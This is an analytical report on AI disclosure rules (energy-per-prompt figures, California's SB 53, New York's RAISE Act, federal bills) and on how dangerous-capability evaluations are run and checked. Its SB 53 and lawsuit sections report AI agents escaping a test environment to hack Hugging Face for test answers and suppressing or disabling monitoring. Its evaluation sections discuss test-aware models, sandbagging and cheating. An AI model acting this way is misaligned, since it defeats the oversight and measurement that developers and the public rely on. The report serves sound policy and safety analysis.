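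Developers could also fear misleading comparisons, and the 38-fold gap between Mistral's and Google's figures shows that the danger is real. But withholding figures has led to worse comparisons. In April 2025 *Misinformation by Omission* surveyed 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 gave a figure of 3 Wh per query or said that a query used ten times as much energy as a Google search. The "10 times" came from a 2023 remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI. Someone got 3 Wh by multiplying it by a figure for web searches that Google published in 2009. If Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh is right, the popular one was almost nine times too high. OpenAI waited about 20 months to offer a figure of its own.

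### What people do with an energy label

A common scale would make comparisons fairer and might also change what people choose. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, tested the effect on choice in an online experiment with 365 British adults. Each participant chose between two fictional AI models, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Some participants also saw an energy grade modelled on the EU's appliance label, which gave the five-star model an F and the three-star model a B.

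Showing energy grades raised the share of participants who chose the three-star model from 4.7% to 39.3%, making the odds of choosing it about 13 times higher. Most participants still chose the model graded F. The grades had a stronger effect on people who already cared about the environment.

Both options secretly ran the same model, GPT-4o mini. Among participants who had seen the energy grades, those who picked the "efficient" option reported lower satisfaction and lower quality. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people experience worse results because they expect them. That is plausible but not certain, since participants chose their own groups and may have differed in other ways. The low star rating alone could also have caused the disappointment, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the energy grade.

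The study's task also took only ten minutes, paid participants £1 and had nothing at stake. Someone who needs legal advice or working software may care less about the label's grade. Still, the jump from 4.7% to 39.3% is large enough that a smaller effect could persist in ordinary use. The label worked by letting participants compare two models on one scale as they chose between them. Google's median and Altman's average don't give users that comparison.

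### Companies choose the unit and the boundary

Developers have mostly chosen units and boundaries that suit them. Nothing here suggests that the published figures are false, but a correct figure can still give a misleading picture of overall consumption. Google said the energy used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. A median can fall because chips and software improve, or because a company adds a feature that generates many trivial prompts. In either case, total consumption can still rise.

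A company's reported emissions can fall while its electricity use rises. Microsoft's electricity use almost tripled between 2020 and 2024, from 10.8 to 29.8 million MWh, while its market-based Scope 2 emissions fell by 43%, according to figures in Internet Policy Review's *Not greenwashing, but still…*. Outsiders can see this contrast only because Microsoft published its electricity use as well as its emissions. They cannot make the same comparison for OpenAI, which has given an energy figure for one query but no total.

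Garland and Heneghan propose a list of facts that should accompany any figure per prompt. A provider would state what counts as one request, the length of the input and output, whether the figure is a mean or a median, the model and hardware, how busy the machines were, which equipment and overheads it counted, and the place and period used to calculate any carbon figure. That would stop readers from comparing Mistral's grams with Google's as if they measured the same thing. It would not reveal the number of requests or the energy used in training, which their study leaves out. A legislator who wanted those figures would have to require them explicitly, because a developer required to report only energy per prompt could report less every year while its total electricity use doubled.

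## Safety reporting in the United States: California's SB 53 and later bills

Until California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, developers also decided what to publish about dangerous capabilities. The law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. It grew out of an early version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the study that drew lessons from the oil industry. According to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, California was the first state to regulate frontier developers directly.

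### Whom the law covers, and for what

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those it uses for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk but below California's threshold.

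Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law's penalty section covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it for breaking these rules.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A model's ability to help someone poison ten people would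 fall outside the definition, even if an evaluation clearly showed it.

### A policy that the company writes and must then obey

The central document is the frontier AI framework, which a large developer publishes on its website. The developer describes how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies as a result, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The framework also has to cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

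No official approves the framework, but the law requires a developer to comply with what it wrote. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused OpenAI of breaking the law, says of developers, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. An outsider can tell when a company has broken a promise to run a particular biology test on every model and publish the score beside a human expert's, but hardly anyone can tell when it has broken a promise to run "appropriate evaluations". A company can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. It could therefore legally drop an inconvenient commitment shortly before a release.

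Energy law has nothing quite like this. A rule that let each data centre choose its own efficiency target, and fined only those that missed theirs, would favour operators that set easy targets. The argument for letting AI developers set their own safety targets is the same as for the flexible wording of Article 55 of the EU AI Act, that a prescribed test would soon be out of date.

### What the public learns about evaluations

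A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments that the developer's framework called for, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps taken to follow the framework. It can be part of a system card, so a company that already published one could keep its usual format.

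SB 53 does not prescribe a test method, a minimum effort for elicitation or a format for the results. A developer that had run the virus-protocol study described in the first section could report that it had tested whether the model helps non-experts with virology, that it had found some benefit, and that the result was below its threshold for further safeguards. That would probably satisfy the law, but a reader wouldn't learn the size of the benefit, the number of participants or which version of the model they used. An outside expert would want all of these details before accepting the conclusion. The EU's documentation form at least requires a developer to enter a number for energy.

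A developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than the secrecy clause in the EU's data centre rules because readers can see that something is missing and an investigator can later demand the original.

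SB 53 does not require anyone to check a developer's report. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but the Legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. A developer must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it apparently doesn't have to use any. California's emissions law, SB 253, does require independent assurance, at least on paper.

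### What goes to the state

Two further kinds of report go to the California Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with wildfires and earthquakes.

| Report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Review every year; publish changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | By the release of the model | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
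| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The quarterly summaries exist because a developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and a report on release day would come too late to warn anyone about that use. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send the summaries, but they must report incidents.

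An incident is "critical" in four cases:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to draw it out doesn't count.

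The deadline runs from the date the developer discovers the incident. A developer that learned on 20 March of an incident on 1 March would have until 4 April to report it, and one that never discovered the incident would have no deadline. Poor monitoring therefore postpones the duty to report. By contrast, a utility bills its customers for electricity whether or not they track their own use.

Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law. The office must publish a yearly summary of incidents, without naming companies, but only from January 2027, so the public does not yet know how many reports the office has received.

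### Insiders and fines

Without an auditor, the developer's own staff are best placed to catch a false report. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and tell the authorities or a manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

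California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalties. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it does not publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, does not report an incident or does not follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect them.

A $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion. The EU could fine the same company up to 3%, or 300 times as much. But the section does not specify how to count violations, and the total penalty could depend more on their number than on the cap.

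### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

In July, OpenAI announced that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. By late August, the company was asking California for stricter rules, according to the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Such a request can be sincere and still benefit the company, because a firm with a large legal department can handle new duties more easily than a smaller rival. OpenAI's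 advantage would depend on whether new rules kept the $500 million threshold, which spares small developers most of the work.

The September allegation was more specific. It concerned the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May, which Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI promised in the framework to assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier had its own safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice lists the same four risks, so OpenAI probably wrote the framework with both laws in mind.

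OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026 and stressed the missing loss-of-control assessments.

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. It had published evaluations of these models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. Under the older policy, OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cyber capability, the highest level, which means the model can carry out advanced attacks by itself. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the cyber risk. But the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, according to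 the Midas Project, so the older results can't replace the missing tier for that risk.

The central question is which document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. If it is the May document, OpenAI either assigned no tiers, which would seem to break its own framework, or assigned them privately, in which case its transparency reports should have summarised the results. OpenAI's best answer is that the Preparedness Framework sets the binding commitments and the May document only explains them, but that is hard to reconcile with the May document's description of tiers and the safeguards attached to each.

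Three violations at the maximum penalty would cost $3 million. If a court counted each missing tier separately, three releases with four risks each would be 12 violations, and the maximum would be $12 million.

The episode does show that an outsider can check compliance with part of this law by reading public documents. The Midas Project compared a promise by OpenAI with three such documents and found a discrepancy, without needing access to the company's models or staff. It could not have judged the quality of OpenAI's cyber tests this way.

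### The Attorney General's suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena and said it was also monitoring the wider industry (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). By then, the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly likely to escalate its own probe of OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

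On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of "unsafe experiments" whose costs fall on the public.

OpenAI accepts some of the facts. It acknowledged in an August report that experimental models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity evaluations, and had compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets. The harm therefore came from a dangerous-capability evaluation itself. Measuring electricity use doesn't carry this risk, but lawmakers who require more testing have to consider how developers will contain the tests.

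The rest is allegation. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that:

- OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments, while assuring the public that it kept those experiments under strict control.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
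- It broke its own internal policies.
- It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The complaint also concerns what OpenAI disclosed afterwards. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports from the filing that, according to Bonta, OpenAI made only 27 incidents public, although it told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats this alleged obstruction as central to the case.

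OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The statement Boone quotes does not address the figure of 80 or the allegation about withheld records.

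### Where SB 53 is missing

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither the caption nor the introduction names SB 53, and Xinhua, Boone and Johnson report no claim under it.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, rather than SB 53's $1 million. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of customers a false assurance misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

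Bonta could still invoke SB 53 by arguing that a breach of it is also unfair competition, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a practice as "unlawful" if it breaks another law. His allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies resembles the SB 53 offence of a developer breaking its own framework.

One likely reason for not using SB 53 directly is that its penalty section provides for a fine after the event, whereas the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models. Another is that SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, notes that the reporting duty is limited to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Nobody seems to have been hurt at Hugging Face, and the incident there, which involved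 five datasets, fell far short of $1 billion in damage.

KQED's summary leaves out the deception category, which doesn't require an injury. That category excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so a prosecutor might argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the agents deceived OpenAI's own monitoring and that this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A later disclosure looks closer to the definition. Boone reports that OpenAI said in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether OpenAI sent the state an incident report about this is confidential.

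Bonta had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. OpenAI did give the state a count of the escapes, but according to the complaint it did so in an admission to the Attorney General's Office, which was already investigating. An AI safety reporting law should have produced that number without an investigation. To do so, it would have to cover escapes that hurt no one, much as aviation regulators collect reports of near misses.

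Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups filed a case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges a series of autonomous attacks by the companies' models, including one on an Australian government health database. The groups want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, and a private plaintiff suing under the Unfair Competition Law must show that it lost money or property, which may be difficult for a group whose complaint is about danger to everyone.

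### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's law. The amended act therefore uses similar thresholds and requires a similar published framework.

New York's law gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, so a company that learned of one on 20 March would have to report it by 23 March, 12 days before California's deadline. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed a stricter version, with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

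New York's most useful addition is an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish yearly reports about them. California sends its reports to an emergency agency and leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, so no Californian official works full-time on reading safety frameworks and asking why a tier is missing. New York will have such an official, but it doesn't require an independent audit either, and the office will depend largely on what developers choose to write.

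### Three proposals in Congress

Federal proposals would give officials much more power to check AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares the three main ones. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remain in force. None has become law.

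| | Status | Who checks | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | None |
| RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | A state office, mostly from developers' reports | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | A federal regulator, through evaluations | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | A federal regulator, through evaluations | Yes; release needs approval |
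| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes |

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Officials could still evaluate and block a model, but its developer would have no fixed standard to meet, and a court reviewing the decision would have little to judge it against.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on the developer, who could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Under SB 53, a developer releases its model and the state may later try to prove a violation. A thin report would hurt the company under Schiff's bill because a dissatisfied official could withhold approval. The approval requirement could also delay a harmless model if the regulator had too few qualified staff.

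The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest in checking what developers report. It would place evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see how hard testers tried to get a dangerous answer out of a model, which even a detailed report may not reveal. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and Hugging Face is one third party that might benefit. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and at that pace it would release about nine more models before the evaluators started work.

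SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The compelled-speech ruling on California's climate laws protected companies from having to publish predictions and policy judgements, which gives developers another reason to prefer confidential federal reports to public state ones.

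### Federal testing behind closed doors

The federal government already tests models before release without any of these bills. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. It expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

Two government actions made it look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, argued in October that this was in practice a licensing system, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

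Access to the model is a stronger check than anything in SB 53, because officials can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's summary. But The Information reported in early November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not release information about the arrangement. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how thorough the tests are or whether officials treat every company alike. A developer could truthfully write in its California transparency report that the federal government had examined its model, and readers could not find out how demanding the examination was.

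## How a dangerous capability evaluation is run and checked

A safety test's final score doesn't show the choices that determine how demanding the test was. Testers choose a harm, build tasks that stand in for it, draw out the model's best performance, score it, compare the score with a threshold and judge the risk. Two developers can make defensible choices at every step and still reach different conclusions about similar models.

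Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, shows the whole evaluation process for capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with more safeguards, and limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

### Choosing a harm and a threshold

Anthropic uses two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new one. Anthropic found it hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 reached CB-1, so it assumed the model did and applied the matching safeguards, which left open only whether the model reached CB-2.

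Neither capability threshold is a number, so the developer must translate a description such as "could replace a world-leading specialist" into tests before anyone can check whether a model meets it. By contrast, anyone with the training records can tell whether training a model took more than 10^25 operations.

### Tasks that stand in for the harm

Testers assess a weapons threshold using harmless work that needs similar skills, because they can't have people build a weapon. In one of Anthropic's exercises, six PhD biologists, three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would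 have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

Anthropic considered this its strongest piece of evidence for CB-2, because the model seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But all six teams used the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it. And with only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by luck alone.

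Other tasks run on a computer without human partners. In one, the model received RNA sequences with laboratory measurements, predicted the measurements for other sequences and designed new sequences to score as high as possible. The data were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. A biotechnology company had already given the task to 57 people with relevant skills, allowing them two to three hours each. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on the task eight times, with a two-hour limit on tool use and an allowance of one million tokens.

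For many of the weapons-related tests, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Otherwise a refusal could look like a lack of ability. Anthropic expected this version to be about as capable as the final one but did not compare them directly. Even the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming, though Anthropic thought this too rare to change its conclusions.

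### From scores to a judgement

Before scoring, a tester needs a level that counts as worrying. Some of Anthropic's levels come from human performance and others are simply marks it set:

| Test | Level Anthropic considered notable | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.56 |
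| RNA design | Average above 75% of the people tested | Passed, and one attempt beat the best person |

On the first virology task, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than two older Anthropic models, which scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic attributes this to the newer model writing shorter answers and skipping small steps that the marking scheme rewards, rather than to a loss of capability. This is probably right, but it means a developer could bring a model under the 0.80 line by making its answers shorter.

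No formula combines the scores, and a company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The main evidence that it fell short came from people who had worked with the model, who found that it rarely produced truly new ideas and that it carried out plans containing flaws it had already identified. Anthropic could not make the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it didn't know whether they would work. It put the catastrophic risk from new weapons at "low, but higher than for any previous model", and added safeguards to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology.

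The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with a similar decision on Mythos 5.2 in November, but complained that outsiders couldn't tell what higher number would have triggered the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the graders' estimate of 15 working days for that model's biology exercise. This can't be compared with the June figure, which was about five times higher for a less capable model, because the teams worked on a different problem.

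### Why the score depends on effort

Testers can change a score a great deal by putting more or less effort into elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 10% of attempts. It fails on the other 90%, so if the attempts are independent, the chance that ten in a row all fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

chance of at least one success in ten = 1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

Two developers could accurately report success rates of 10% and 65% for the same model on the same task if they allowed it different numbers of attempts. A reader could reconcile the figures only if each report gave that number.

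Testers can also miss an ability altogether if they make only a few attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, eight attempts have a 43% chance (0.9^8) of producing no successes. Testers would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

In practice, a model's repeated attempts at a task are not fully independent. METR, an American non-profit that tests many frontier models, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that took a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate on a single attempt would be 50%. Ten attempts at each task would raise that only to about 67%, whereas it would rise to 99.9% if the attempts were independent.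 A report should therefore show results task by task, because readers can't tell from the average alone how much more attempts would help.

How much extra attempts help also depends on whether the person making them can tell which one worked. An attacker trying to break into a computer knows this at once, so the 65% figure applies. Someone who asks for ten laboratory protocols and can't tell the good one from the nine bad ones still has a chance of success closer to 10%.

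Effort also includes the time, computing and hints a model is given. Anthropic repeated its RNA task with a 24-hour limit, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5 improved on every measure except its predictions across the full set of sequences. Because Anthropic changed all three conditions together, the results don't show which ones helped.

METR tries to keep its own effort consistent. It first adjusts the software around a model, such as the tools the model can use, on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. Reviewers check whether the model cheated or ran out of tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

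A score shows only the minimum a model can do, however carefully testers work. Training compute implies a minimum energy use for a run but no minimum knowledge of biology for the model, so a low score could always mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test can no longer distinguish between new models once they all score close to 100%. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it. By May 2026 METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

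In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from new, harder tasks. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would take a little over seven months to outgrow a test with room for a fourfold improvement. Replacing the test is slow, because timing two skilled people on each of 31 tasks of 27 hours would take 1,674 hours, most of a working year for one person.

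Tasks without a checkable answer stay useful as tests for longer but are harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A similar weakness in judgement kept Mythos 5 below CB-2, so developers will need more of these tests, which take experts' time.

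METR publishes its data, so outsiders can test its numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, allowed for errors in the recorded times people took to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a consistent bias in the human times could shift an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at METR's rate of growth. A law that took effect at, say, a 40-hour horizon could therefore apply four months early or late because of bias in the contractors' times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard for AI, since going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

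Tests can also overstate what a model can do. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam got his estimates by converting scores from one benchmark into another, so the exact multiples deserve little trust, but the direction agrees with METR's finding. Tidy tasks can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Weak elicitation has the opposite effect, but a reader can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

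### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or an obvious marking scheme. If it then behaves differently, the result is a poor guide to what it will do for real users. It might follow the rules more carefully than usual. It might also perform badly on purpose, known as sandbagging, which would lead the developer to underestimate its abilities.

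Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested or graded and did not always express it in words. This limits the simplest check, reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Anthropic therefore also looked for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity and tried suppressing them. Dishonest owners can distort electricity meter readings, but capability testers also have to consider whether the model itself is affecting the measurement.

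Reading a model's reasoning can still help. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The same review found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Someone who had only the scores could have mistaken cheating for success.

Events outside the planned test can be more informative than the test itself. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by a model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". It cited the disclosure of incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

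### Results that help attackers or rivals

A report can be unsafe to publish even with the prompts left out. If a developer announced that its model was especially good at one stage of making a weapon, the announcement would draw attackers' attention to that stage. The independent body that McCaslin and colleagues propose for hazardous details may therefore need to see some of the results as well.

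METR and Anthropic tried a similar arrangement in November for details that could help rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

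That is a reasonable safety concern for anyone who fears a race, and it also protects Anthropic's business. Readers can't tell how much each motive contributed, but they know that evidence is missing and which conclusions depend on it.

### What each check can establish

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting standard, such as STREAM | Whether readers have the facts they need to interpret a score | A poor test, or a false figure |
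| Recalculation from published data | Whether the statistics hold up | Mistakes made while running the test |
| Repetition by an outside evaluator | Whether other testers get a similar result | Abilities that neither group managed to elicit |
| Government testing | Whether officials' own tests support the developer's conclusion | Anything outside the tests; the public may never see the results |
| Access to logs and staff | Cheating, broken runs and signs of sandbagging | Reasoning the model did not write down; records the developer withheld |

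Reporting standards require the fewest resources. They also help a developer's own testing teams, which McCaslin and colleagues note often work under intense time pressure before a release, making errors more likely. Outsiders can apply a standard without anyone's permission. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports published before STREAM existed with that standard, to find where better reporting would most help readers. In the example above, a standard would have caught the missing number of attempts, but it could not have shown whether ten attempts were enough.

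Checking whether a developer's elicitation brought out a model's full capability requires someone else to run the model. If an outside evaluator gets a much higher score, that shows the developer's elicitation was weak. A matching score is weaker evidence that the elicitation was good, because both may have used the same methods or stopped too early. Evaluators who have little time, or who can only use the public version of a model, which may refuse requests, are particularly likely to match a developer's score that is too low.

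Government testers may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that companies don't. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's cyber abilities and safeguards, and Anthropic included the findings in its system card. By contrast, the public learns nothing about the American government's tests.

Reviewers can check logs and question staff to find out whether the original test went as described, which they cannot learn by repeating it. For GPT-5, METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. This check still relies on the developer to answer truthfully, much as an accountant giving limited assurance relies partly on what a company's staff say.

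### When outsiders disagree with the developer

Outside evaluators often agree with the developer. Anthropic said in both June and September that METR's tests were consistent with its own view that the models did not pose a high risk from automated research.

By November it was less clear whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets this threshold when its AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and had not seen the unredacted report.

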